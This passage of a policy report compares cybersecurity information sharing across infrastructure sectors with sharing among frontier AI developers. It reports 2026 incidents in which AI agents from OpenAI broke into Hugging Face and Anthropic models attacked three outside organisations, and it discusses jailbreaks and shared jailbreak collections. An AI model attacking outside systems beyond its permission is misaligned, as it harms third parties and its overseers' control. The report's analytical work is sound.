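Personal relationships are the most widely supported explanation for success. All 14 agencies and six of the seven other bodies told GAO that strong relationships made sharing more effective. But officials from weak and strong sectors agreed on this, so their answers don't show why some sectors do better, or why good relationships form in some places and not others. Atkins and Lawson say that trust often begins with personal relationships and grows through repeated dealings. Regulation can create such dealings,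 as when TSA and the pipeline companies spent two years negotiating changes to TSA's directive. Relationships may therefore be one of the ways regulation works rather than a separate explanation.

Organised sectors may also have attracted regulation, and their organisation may explain both the rules and the successful partnership. Kayyem and Zabierek recall in *Reframing the Debate on Cybersecurity Regulations* that the first significant bill to set mandatory cybersecurity requirements for critical infrastructure reached Congress in February 2012. The requirements became voluntary standards during the debate, but the bill still failed in the Senate. Without a general law, binding rules developed one industry at a time, and they were easier to introduce where a suitable body already existed. The electricity industry had already created NERC, while water associations have had to ask Congress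 to create an equivalent.

The pipeline case is some evidence against this explanation. TSA imposed rules on pipelines because of an attack, not because the industry had become better organised, and interviews suggest that cooperation improved afterwards.

### How much eight cases can settle

Treating each of the five characteristics in the first table as either present or absent gives 32 possible combinations, and eight cases can cover at most eight of them. For example, none of the eight cases is a highly concentrated industry with strong rivalry and strict security rules.

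Chance is a bigger problem than it may appear. Suppose that four of eight partnerships succeed, and that four of the eight have some characteristic with no connection to success. There are 70 ways to choose which four have it. In one of these, the characteristic matches the successes perfectly, and in another 16 it matches with one exception on each side. An irrelevant characteristic would therefore look like a good predictor 17 times in 70, or about 24 per cent of the time. With five independent characteristics of this kind, the probability that at least one looks good is

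1 − (53/70)⁵ ≈ 0.75.

A researcher who tested five useless predictors on eight cases would usually find one that seemed to work. This is only an illustration, because the real sector characteristics aren't independent of one another. Still, it is a good reason not to rely on matching patterns alone, and to prefer explanations that have a plausible mechanism and supporting evidence from within an industry.

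The comparison also relies on famous cases rather than a random selection. Researchers study Colonial and Salt Typhoon because the attackers succeeded, and INPO because it impressed people. Other official sectors, such as dams and commercial facilities, receive far less attention. If many unregulated sectors have effective but little-known partnerships, the comparison would miss them and exaggerate the value of regulation.

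The sectors also differed in the attackers they faced. A criminal gang stopped Colonial, a state intelligence campaign entered the carriers' networks, and the two safety programmes had no attackers. A partnership that could keep out a criminal gang might fail against a state, so a bad outcome can reflect a strong attacker as much as a weak partnership.

Given these limits, the comparison is more useful for ruling out strong claims than for ranking the predictors. It gives good reason to reject the idea that large firms or active trade associations are enough on their own to make a partnership succeed. The evidence for regulatory pressure is more persuasive than the evidence for the other predictors because it includes changes and differences within industries as well as differences between them. But eight cases are not enough to determine how much pressure a sector needs, or how much a given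 rule would reduce the chance of a successful attack.

Better data would help more than additional interviews. CISA publishes a catalogue of software flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. Researchers could measure how long companies in different sectors take to fix each flaw after CISA lists it, and whether this changes when a new rule takes effect. Comparing a newly regulated industry with a similar unregulated one over the same period would help separate the effect of the rule from general improvements in security. But companies would need to provide the data or allow someone to scan their systems, and those most willing may have the best defences.

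### Joint work with the most important companies

Atkins and Lawson later argued, in the 2022 journal version of *Integration of Effort*, that the government needs something different from both voluntary partnership and ordinary regulation. They reason that the state has to act because its interests and those of infrastructure owners are only partly aligned, and companies will not voluntarily do everything the public needs. But security conditions change quickly, and companies and government each hold some of the information and tools needed to respond. They conclude that standard regulatory tools are unlikely to produce security.

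Atkins and Lawson propose instead that the government plan and operate closely with systemically important firms, those whose failure would do the widest damage. They describe these firms as relatively few and say the form of the partnership must suit each sector. They consider the recommendations of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created to review national cyber strategy, valuable but not enough to solve the problem.

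This can be consistent with their finding that regulatory pressure predicts success if pressure persuades companies to cooperate but regulators cannot write rules in advance for every attack.

*Actionable Cyber Intelligence* (2023), by the presidential advisory council NIAC, recommends a Critical Infrastructure Command Center where executives and cyber experts from energy, finance and communications would work with intelligence analysts in a classified setting. NIAC found that several existing ways of sharing information were valuable and should continue, but thought they did not go far enough. CRISP already does something similar to the proposed center on a smaller scale, and its early warning about Volt Typhoon is perhaps the best evidence for the approach.

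The approach would leave many organisations out. A classified centre for the largest companies would not have led a small water utility to change its default password. It might also exclude the software and service suppliers those companies depend on. The Carnegie Endowment also urges the government and the most critical financial firms to consider the unintended consequences of closer national security cooperation. For example, a bank might find it harder to convince foreign customers that it is independent of American intelligence.

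Joint work could also fail if it puts a company's engineers beside officials who can fine the company, because the engineers may hide mistakes that the team needs to know about. The same concern kept supervisors out of FS-ISAC's channels. The Department of Energy largely avoids this problem because it does not regulate electric utilities' security. Other lead agencies, such as EPA and TSA, regulate the companies they are supposed to help, so they would need to separate the two jobs convincingly.

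Others would keep both regulation and collaboration but improve each. In a 2023 study for CSC 2.0, the Solarium Commission's successor, Brooks and colleagues conclude that gradual reform has not improved lead agencies enough, and they put much of the responsibility on the government to become a better partner. Lin and Saebeler propose a mandatory minimum level of security that would still let operators innovate and adjust quickly to new needs. Kayyem and Zabierek also want mandates alongside collaboration, and they blame business groups for a lasting belief that mandates only burden companies and encourage box-ticking.

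The evidence favors combining rules with joint analysis over using either alone. Rules seem to work best on routine weaknesses that companies neglect, such as old accounts and missing updates, while joint analysis is more useful against attackers who change their methods. The pipeline sector has come closest to trying this combination since 2021, but nobody appears to have published figures on whether pipelines are now harder for attackers to enter.

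## How the frontier AI industry compares with these sectors

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the current limit of capability. Its most valuable asset is its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them can run the model. Developers began organising joint security work only in 2023, so there is no long record to judge, but the other sectors can suggest what to expect.

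### How many developers there are

The number of frontier AI companies depends on how capable a model must be to qualify as frontier. Epoch AI, a research group, combines results from more than 50 tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table shows the best score for each of nine companies, using data through June 2026.

| Developer | Country | Model | Score | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
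| OpenAI | US | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | Secret |
| Anthropic | US | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | Secret |
| Google | US | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | Secret |
| Meta | US | Muse Spark | 154.6 | Secret |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | Secret |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.2 | 152.7 | Published |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K2.6 | 151.4 | Published |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 149.7 | Published |
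| xAI | US | Grok 4.3 Beta | 148.9 | Secret |

OpenAI and Anthropic scored higher than the rest, but each score has a margin of error of several points, so the two are too close to rank. Concentration properly refers to shares of assets or output, and these scores are only a proxy for those shares. But if the frontier means the top few rows, the industry is at least as concentrated as mobile telecommunications.

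The Frontier Model Forum, a safety body funded by the largest US developers, uses a lower threshold. Its *Our mission* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. In June 2026 the best year-old model on Epoch's index scored below 150, so by that definition Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot all had frontier models.

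Chinese companies are close behind the American leaders. Epoch AI found that every leading model since 2023 came from the United States and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months. The model Alibaba released in May 2026, for example, scored about the same as one Google had released six months earlier.

Including Chinese developers in the count does not increase the number of likely partners. Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek publish the weights of their best models, so they have little reason to join a partnership against weight theft. American agencies also regard Chinese state groups as one of the main threats, so they would be very unlikely to share classified warnings with Chinese companies.

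Developers train and run many of their models in data centres that belong to Amazon, Microsoft or Google, and most of the chips come from Nvidia. These suppliers are also few, but a mistake at any of them could expose several developers at once. All three data centre owners also build AI models, so a developer that tells its host about a break-in may be telling a rival.

Olson's argument predicts that a group as small as the frontier AI developers will cooperate. In the earlier example, a firm had to bear a tenth of the preventable losses to gain from contributing, and each of six equal developers would bear a sixth. But there are just as few big phone carriers, and that was not enough to make their partnership work.

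Having few developers also helps less against theft than against most threats, because a thief needs to succeed only once. Suppose each developer has a 5 per cent chance of having its weights stolen in a given year. The chance of at least one theft is about 10 per cent with two developers, and about 26 per cent with the six in the table that keep their best weights secret. A careful developer can lower its own risk but can't make the others more careful.

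### A lead that lasts seven weeks

OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch's index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models, including Claude 3 Opus, held the lead for a median of about seven weeks.

OpenAI led on Epoch's scores from June 2025 to June 2026, except for about three weeks after Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead "changed hands 17 times", but Epoch counts changes between models, and often one OpenAI model overtook another. Some of the changes were also smaller than the margin of error. The lead therefore passes between companies less often than the figure suggests, although rivals are never far behind. A rival that learned something that saved it two weeks of work would close more than a quarter of a seven-week lead.

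Only some security information could reveal research secrets of that kind. The table gives a rough judgement of what a rival might learn.

| Security fact | What else a rival could learn from it |
|---|---|
| The network address of an attacker | Almost nothing |
| The size of a stolen weights file | Roughly how large the model is |
| The names of files an intruder opened | Which research projects are under way |
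| How someone got past a model's safeguards | How the safeguards work and what they miss |
| A full log of what an AI agent did without permission | How the company trains its agents, and what an unreleased model can do |

Suppose a developer tells its rivals that an intruder copied a two-terabyte file of model weights. If each weight takes up one byte, the model has about two trillion weights. Developers often keep a model's size secret, and rivals could use it to estimate what the model costs to run.

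Gal-Or and Ghose's model of competing firms implies that developers will share the facts near the top of the table and withhold those near the bottom, which are the most useful for understanding why a defence failed. Security companies largely avoid this problem, but a developer's most useful reports would be about itself.

### Antitrust law

American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and regulators may treat an exchange of sensitive business information as evidence of such an agreement. The exemption in the 2015 information-sharing law covers cyber threat information, but not prices, customer lists or plans for future competition.

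The exemption clearly covers an attacker's network address, but it may not cover a trick that gets a chatbot to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, because the trick threatens the public more than any computer system. A developer that warns its rivals it will delay a model for two months to fix a weakness is also revealing its plans. A joint promise to delay models would be riskier still, because it restricts competition whatever the motive.

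The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, which enforce antitrust law, said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Developers' lawyers may not find this very reassuring in 2026. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has described the large developers' safety campaign as a way to shut out competitors through compliance costs, according to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a commentary newsletter that takes the same view.

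Antitrust law probably discourages joint decisions about releasing models much more than it discourages warnings about attackers. A company that would rather not share information can also use the law as an excuse, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether its legal concern is real.

### Security duties on developers

Developers have some binding security duties, but most of the American rules let developers decide how much protection is enough. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety plan that covers how they secure unreleased model weights. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

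Developers must also report critical safety incidents to California's emergency office, normally within 15 days. But the theft of a model's weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury, so the rule would not require a developer to report that a spy had copied the weights and kept them for later.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, broadly follows California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

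The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the models and the equipment they run on. The Act does not define "adequate", but an accompanying code of practice gives more detail. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined. Companies that sign agree to report serious security breaches, including the theft of model weights, within five days.

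The size of the penalties matters as much as the wording. Under the earlier inequality, a company complies if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds the cost of complying. Suppose good security costs a developer $100 million. A single $1 million penalty would not be enough to make the developer comply, even if detection were certain. The European Commission can fine providers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover, which is $1.5 billion for a developer with a turnover of $50 billion. With a fine that large, a 7 per cent chance of detection would be enough. The Commission gained the power to fine these companies only in August 2026, so nobody yet knows how willing it is to do so.

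On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, signed an accord at the White House. According to AI Central, under the 308-word document each company "should" monitor its models' capabilities, give an internal team the power to verify its controls, submit to an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge. The accord sets no deadlines, names no auditors and provides no penalties. The signatories acknowledge in it that making the measures law might eventually make sense.

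The next day, the FTC announced an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, covering what they disclosed and how they contained their AI agents after a series of incidents. An investigation can put real pressure on a company, but it examines particular past events and does not establish what protection other companies need.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also planning to regulate themselves through a shared standards body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the project on 15 September. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) says the body is modelled on FINRA, the self-regulator for American brokers. The three companies hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and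 Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

That last detail would remove much of what makes FINRA effective. Brokers generally have to belong to FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. INPO's authority also depended on the nuclear regulator. Without similar government support, the new authority could criticise a careless developer but not stop it from operating.

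The regulatory backstop is therefore weak in the United States and stronger, though untested, in Europe. Other sectors' experience suggests that developers will share warnings about attackers without much pressure, but may leave gaps in their own defences. Public evidence can't confirm this because none of these laws requires developers to publish security test results.

### Theft, copying and attacks on service

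Weight theft can do great harm without interrupting the developer's service. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection could copy in a little over two hours. The developer still has its model, and its customers notice nothing. The thief can run the model without the developer's safeguards, perhaps to write malware or plan other attacks, and much of the resulting harm falls on people who have no connection with the developer.

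Atkins and Lawson found that one of the main predictors of a partnership's success is whether attacks stop companies' operations. Weight theft does not stop a developer's operations, so developers have less incentive to cooperate. The closest parallel is Salt Typhoon's spying on phone carriers.

Fast competition may weaken the incentive further. If a new model overtakes the old one after about seven weeks, the developer's old weights lose much of their commercial value anyway. A thief may benefit for longer, because a Chinese agency that stole the leading American weights would be about seven months ahead of China's own developers, on Epoch's average.

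Frontier AI developers have selfish reasons to prevent theft. Model weights are expensive to produce, a competitor could study stolen ones, and customers might leave a company that could not protect its own secrets. These reasons are probably enough to make developers pay for ordinary protection, but not necessarily for the much more expensive defences needed against a determined state.

Someone can also copy a model without breaking in, through a method called distillation. The copier opens customer accounts, sends the model many questions and trains another model on the answers. The copy is usually imperfect, but making it can be much cheaper than developing the same skills from scratch. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum published a brief on the hostile use of distillation, according to its *Publications*.

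Copying seems more likely than weight theft to encourage cooperation, because it creates cheap competitors that threaten every developer selling access to a secret model. The same copier may also open accounts with several developers. If Anthropic told OpenAI which payment details and network addresses a copier used, OpenAI could close matching accounts without learning much about Anthropic's research. But the developers would have to be careful, because sharing a list of suspicious accounts would reveal some of their customers.

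An attack that floods a developer's servers with traffic most resembles the attacks on banks in 2012 and 2013. Everyone can see the outage, and the same method would work against other developers. But developers do not depend on one another as banks do, and customers can switch to another chatbot when one stops working, so a rival may gain from the outage unless the attack hits a data centre that both companies use.

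In 2026, the AI industry faced a danger that differed from the usual shared threat because it came from developers' own products. In July, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* reports that models from both OpenAI and Anthropic had attacked real targets during recent tests. In the article, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, points out that such a failure leaves no flaw to patch and no signature for others to look for. He thinks near misses would be the most valuable thing to share.

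Runaway AI agents are more like accidents at a nuclear plant than burglaries, because the same kind of mistake can recur at another developer. Evidence from the older safety programmes may therefore apply better to them than to the theft of model weights.

### The case for and against a shared fate

The government's reaction in 2026 is the best evidence that developers have a shared fate. The agent incidents that AI Central describes in detail involved OpenAI, but the FTC is also investigating Anthropic and other companies. Competitors that rarely agree also signed the same accord, and three of them are trying to set up a common standards body. They seem to expect that one company's mistake could lead to rules for all of them.

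Developers also share data centres, chips and software. A flaw in any of these could expose several companies at once, although the exposure would come from the shared flaw rather than from another developer's failure.

But the government has also acted against a single developer. Hersman (2026) recounts in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* how it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models for more than two weeks in June, while Anthropic's competitors could keep selling theirs.

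Some AI companies have used a competitor's failure to promote their own products, whereas nuclear operators did not respond to Three Mile Island by advertising a different kind of reactor. In *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, NVIDIA argues, perhaps correctly, that the attack on Hugging Face showed why defenders need open models. Closed AI tools could not tell attackers from defenders and blocked part of the investigation, so Hugging Face used Z.ai's open GLM-5.2 to analyse more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions.

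Developers' shared fate therefore seems to depend mostly on regulation. It would be stronger if officials responded to one company's failure with rules for all developers, and weaker if they punished only the company at fault. This judgement is based on a few months of events. Researchers could test it by checking whether other developers lose customers or market value after one has an accident, as researchers have done for chemical companies.

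### Who belongs to which industry body

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum's membership page listed the same six companies in June 2025, and the Forum has not announced anyone joining or leaving since. xAI, Nvidia and the Chinese developers are not among the six. Applicants must prove they can build frontier models or deploy them at scale, and must show a commitment to safety and security.

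The Forum's three tasks are to identify good practices and support standards, advance research, and help companies, governments and others share information. It concentrates on severe risks, such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks. Frontier Model Forum lists Chris Meserole as executive director but does not give the size of his staff. Members' fees pay for the work, and a board of their representatives oversees it.

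The Forum does not lobby, which should help it avoid the conflict that the oil spill commission saw in the American Petroleum Institute. However, it does advise the government, and it testified to Congress in June 2026. Its members also choose its board, so criticising a member may be awkward.

By July 2026 the Forum had published 18 short briefs. Judging by their titles, most are about testing models for dangerous abilities or setting limits on them, and only a few, such as a 2024 brief on basic security practices, are about protecting the developers themselves. The Forum's arrangements for exchanging threat information are newer than most of these briefs. The number of publications also measures only the Forum's activity.

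Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026, soon after the attack on Hugging Face. StorageReview's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Launches With 35+ Members* noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were missing. Nvidia's own list has since grown to more than 100 partners, but those three and Meta are not among them. The list includes Amazon, Microsoft, the French developer Mistral and xAI, under its newer name SpaceXAI. It also includes four of the six companies that formally founded the Cyber Threat Alliance, so some partners have years of experience sharing threat information with rivals.

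The alliance develops open security tools. According to Campus Technology's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026), the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after open-source software, took over the alliance's governance in September, which should make it easier for Nvidia's competitors to trust it. The alliance's members have also proposed an exchange for reports of AI incidents and near misses. After an incident, the exchange could collect prompts, logs, configurations and model versions, which are the details a developer would least like its rivals to see.

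The alliance also has a political purpose. In its announcement, Nvidia asks policymakers not to restrict open models. Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, said in Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) that the company was trying to "get in front of" the debate on regulation. A developer that sells access to closed models might not want to strengthen that campaign by joining.

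When asked whether members would share with rivals, Weatherford acknowledged that some would wonder whether sharing was best for their company, and pointed to the large number of participants. When asked why OpenAI was absent, he said that hundreds of companies were still waiting for the Linux Foundation to vet them. The software company GitLab announced in *Building AI security in the open* (2026) that it had joined in October. More members will make trust harder to maintain, and they can't make up for missing information about the most capable models.

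The absent companies have already joined an older group with Nvidia. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and others launch AI cybersecurity consortium* (2024) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the founders of the Coalition for Secure AI, which works on the security of AI applications.

| Body | Started | Developers taking part |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | 2023 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft |
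| Coalition for Secure AI | 2024 | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, among others |
| Open Secure AI Alliance | 2026 | Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI, among others |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Planned | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google |

Frontier AI was not one of the 16 critical sectors that received a lead agency in 2013. It has several organisations, but none can speak for the whole industry. Strong associations did not predict success in the other sectors, so the number of AI bodies is little reason for optimism. Their overlapping memberships could even do some harm if a developer could satisfy the public by joining one body without sharing useful information with any of them.

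### Telecommunications as the closest match

Of the eight earlier cases, telecommunications is the most similar to frontier AI. A few large, fiercely competitive companies lead each industry, and both have established or fast-growing industry bodies. The United States regulates the security of both only lightly. The most worrying attacker in both is a foreign intelligence service that can take what it wants without interrupting the victim's business. If the similarity holds, AI developers will exchange useful warnings but may not notice a skilled intruder until long after the theft.

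The carriers' one advantage was their decades of work with the government in a joint centre. Developers have no comparable history, and Hersman describes trust between them and the government as "running low" after the events of June 2026.

In other ways, developers may do better than the carriers. Salt Typhoon stole information about the carriers' customers, whereas a thief who copied a model would take the developer's most valuable product. Developers therefore have a stronger reason to protect themselves, even if they ignore the harm to everyone else. The largest developers also have a security duty under European law, with heavy fines for violating it.

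Telecommunications offers little guidance on the danger of AI agents attacking outsiders, because phone networks don't attack other companies on their own. Nuclear power is a better comparison for that danger, but nuclear operators, unlike frontier AI companies, faced little competition for customers and answered to a regulator that could shut them down.

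## What frontier AI companies have shared so far

If frontier AI resembles telecommunications, developers are likely to share warnings about attackers and people copying their models fairly readily, but to be much slower to disclose their own failures. Their conduct in 2025 and 2026 provides a first test of this prediction. There are far more announcements than results, so it matters whether companies actually shared something or only agreed to.

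### The agreement of March 2025

In March 2025, 20 months after the Frontier Model Forum launched, all six of its members signed an agreement to share information about risks specific to frontier AI. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* explains that the companies' experts and lawyers had spent the previous year defining what members could share and arranging legal protections.

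The agreement covers flaws in models, including jailbreaks, which are ways to get a model to ignore its safeguards. It also covers threats from people who try to break into a model or manipulate it, and signs of "capabilities of concern", such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, to carry out cyberattacks or to act dangerously on its own.

Members may use what they receive only for safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, such as detecting threats, testing models and planning for incidents. Suppose Anthropic finds a prompt that gets its model to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, and shares the prompt with OpenAI. OpenAI may try the prompt on its own models, add it to its tests and train the models to refuse, but it may not study the prompt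 to learn how to compete with Anthropic. That limit is hard to enforce because engineers can't forget what they learn from a report.

The agreement covers some of the information that developers have most reason to keep from rivals, such as how someone got past a model's safeguards. But it allows members to share this information without requiring them to, and the Forum has not announced a minimum contribution like the Cyber Threat Alliance's quota.

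### What members say they have delivered

The companies shared some information before the agreement. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on people misusing its models, the Forum arranged for researchers at the other companies to hear about the findings. This resembles the Cyber Threat Alliance's practice of circulating drafts, although the material was going to become public anyway.

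In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported that members had "successfully shared" information of the kinds their agreement covers. According to its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, this included security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. Members had also used the arrangement to develop guidance and test data for prompts that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. In May the Forum reported that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" across member firms.

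These statements are the only public evidence of what passed through the channel, and they come from the Forum, which runs it. The Forum does not say how many items members shared, so its description could fit three jailbreaks a year or three thousand. It also does not say whether all six members contributed or which improvements followed. The Cyber Threat Alliance at least publishes activity measures.

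The need for secrecy explains some of this, since publishing a working jailbreak would help people misuse the models. Publishing totals would be much less dangerous. The Forum could also measure results more easily than most ISACs can, because a member can rerun a shared jailbreak after the others have had time to respond. Suppose 120 of 200 jailbreaks worked on another member's model when first shared, and 20 still worked a month later. If comparable unshared jailbreaks worked as often as before, sharing would be a likely explanation for the drop. An outside tester could make this comparison without publishing the prompts.

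In February, the Forum planned to try sharing information with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. It was still working on this in May. Until it succeeds, a jailbreak that one member reports may keep working on models from xAI, which is not a member.

### Sharing information about copying

The exchange with the best outside confirmation concerns distillation, which means copying a model through its answers. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, a Bloomberg story from April 2026, reports that the three companies were using the Forum to detect copying that violated their terms of service. OpenAI confirmed it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

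All three had a strong financial motive. According to an anonymous source in the same story, US officials estimated that unauthorised copying cost American developers billions of dollars a year in profit. In February Anthropic had said that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had copied its model, and OpenAI had complained to Congress about DeepSeek. None of the three American companies had shown how much Chinese progress depended on copying, so the estimate is hard to check.

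The exchange fits the prediction that copying would bring rivals together because it threatens what they all sell. But people familiar with the exchange told Bloomberg that it remained limited because the companies were unsure what antitrust law allowed. If three competitors agree to close the accounts of a company that wants to sell a cheaper product, the agreement could look like a joint boycott, even if the company is breaking their rules.

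In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's executive director asked Congress for guidance on what developers may share under antitrust and export control law, and said that guidance on hostile distillation would be especially valuable. He also wanted to know when the government might have to publish information that companies had volunteered. The request may be self-interested, since developers would benefit commercially from a broad exemption. But legal uncertainty could also explain why they have shared little about hostile distillation, despite having strong reasons to cooperate on it.

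Better information sharing might not stop determined copiers. Martindale (2026) notes in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that developers may find it easy enough to stop direct copying, but copiers can also buy other people's conversations with a model. A list of suspicious accounts would not help much against such purchases, because the customers who held those conversations may have done nothing unusual.

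### The government's planned ISAC

In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for the Office of the National Cyber Director, the Department of Homeland Security, and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to set up an ISAC for AI. It would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than a sector.

Cybersecurity Dive reported seven months later that a draft memo on the centre was still circulating among agencies. Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said there was no timeline. He wanted to get the centre right so that the industry would not feel the need to create "a separate, parallel group" later.

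By then the Forum's members had been sharing information for months, and in August other companies proposed an exchange of their own. The government's centre appears not to have launched by early October 2026. The delay need not prevent information sharing, because in 1998 the government also planned a single centre and industries then founded their own. But AI companies now have less reason to wait for a federal design, and a late centre would have to persuade them to report the same information twice.

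### The June order and the July clearinghouse

Work on finding flaws in other people's software moved faster. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave the Treasury and other agencies 30 days to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators. Members would avoid searching for the same flaws twice, check that reported flaws were real, and decide which to fix first.

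The order also gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary system for reviewing new models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide whether a model's hacking abilities were advanced enough for the system to cover it. The developer of a covered model could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order's section on new models does not authorise compulsory licensing.

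The White House launched the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline. Reuters describes it as a link between leading AI developers and providers of essential services (*US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*). The government did not name the companies taking part. An official said industry and government engineers would work together to rank and fix flaws (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*).

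If a developer's model found a flaw in software that hospitals and power companies use, the developer could report it once through the Gold Eagle clearinghouse, learn whether anyone was already working on it, and leave the engineers to arrange a repair with the software's maker. Gold Eagle cannot order the maker to act. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) adds that the administration had not said which agency would run the clearinghouse day to day or how it would protect sensitive data.

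In August, experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) said the government had promised too much, but thought Gold Eagle could help organisations decide which flaws to fix first. That would be useful to a water utility with one technician, because finding more flaws doesn't help if nobody has time to install the updates.

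Gold Eagle mainly asks developers to report weaknesses in other companies' products, much as members of the Cyber Threat Alliance report attacks on other people's networks. Developers lose little by doing this, and it lets them show how capable their models are. Their participation is therefore weak evidence of whether they would report a break-in at their own data centres.

### Eighteen days offline

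On 12 June, ten days after the order on voluntary review, the government forced Anthropic to take down Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of the same model with more safeguards. The government used export controls, which restrict what companies may supply to foreigners. Anthropic disputed the decision and said it was prompted by a jailbreak that worked only in narrow cases. The company restored access on 30 June after reaching an agreement with the government.

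Hersman argues that the episode damaged trust because the two sides had no standard process or agreed facts, and so made up the rules as they went. She says the government's use of its powers seemed "punitive and arbitrary". Gold reports that the White House also asked OpenAI to limit the release of a model, and that the handling of new models had led many in the industry to call for more consistent regulation.

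Such an order could discourage openness. A hypothetical developer that earns $50 billion a year, a fifth of it from the models in question, would lose about $500 million if those models were offline for eighteen days. If telling the government about a jailbreak raised the chance of such an order by one percentage point, each report would have an expected cost of $5 million, while most of the benefit would go to other people. Fear of reporting would be strongest if the government had first learned of the weakness from the company itself.

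The government's action can also be defended. Officials who believe that a model can help attackers break into hospitals can hardly leave it online while they design a process. The threat of another shutdown gives every developer a reason to fix jailbreaks quickly. The shutdown of Peach Bottom strengthened the nuclear industry's own inspectors, but other nuclear operators could see how to avoid a shutdown themselves, while AI developers in June had no comparable standard.

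There is little evidence that the takedown reduced sharing. Hersman's account is a security specialist's argument, and nobody has published a count of reports to the government before and after the takedown. SC Media reported in July that Anthropic was expected to join Gold Eagle and had promised federal officials early access to threat intelligence, so the company did not withdraw from cooperation. But a company can keep attending meetings and still become more careful about what it says there, as oil and gas companies reportedly did after the government ended CIPAC.

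### How quickly companies disclosed incidents

The 2026 incidents in which AI agents reached external systems are a harder test of openness than any agreement, because each involved a developer's own failure. The dates show how long people took to notice each incident and to disclose it.

| Incident | Event | Discovery | First known notice or disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July, when OpenAI linked the attack to its agents | 16 July, publicly by Hugging Face |
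| Anthropic models and three organisations | From April | After mid-July | 30 July, publicly by Anthropic |
| Australian Medicare | 18 June | August | 10 September, to the Australian government |

In the first case, Hugging Face, the victim, announced the attack before OpenAI knew that it was responsible. OpenAI's technical report says the company found on 20 July, four days after the announcement, that its agents had probably carried out the attack. OpenAI published the report on 26 August, and two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own findings the same day. The public waited more than five weeks after OpenAI's discovery for a full account, but did not have to rely on OpenAI's report alone.

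Anthropic disclosed its incidents itself, and Anadolu Agency reported that they dated back to April, at least three months before the announcement. According to The Korea Times' *Top tech companies urge global response against AI cyber threats*, Anthropic found them after the attack on Hugging Face and did not name the three organisations. If OpenAI's trouble led Anthropic to search its own records, that would be a good example of one company's disclosure helping another find a problem. The order of events fits this explanation but does not prove it. Anthropic also had less to lose by disclosing, because its main rival had already admitted something similar.

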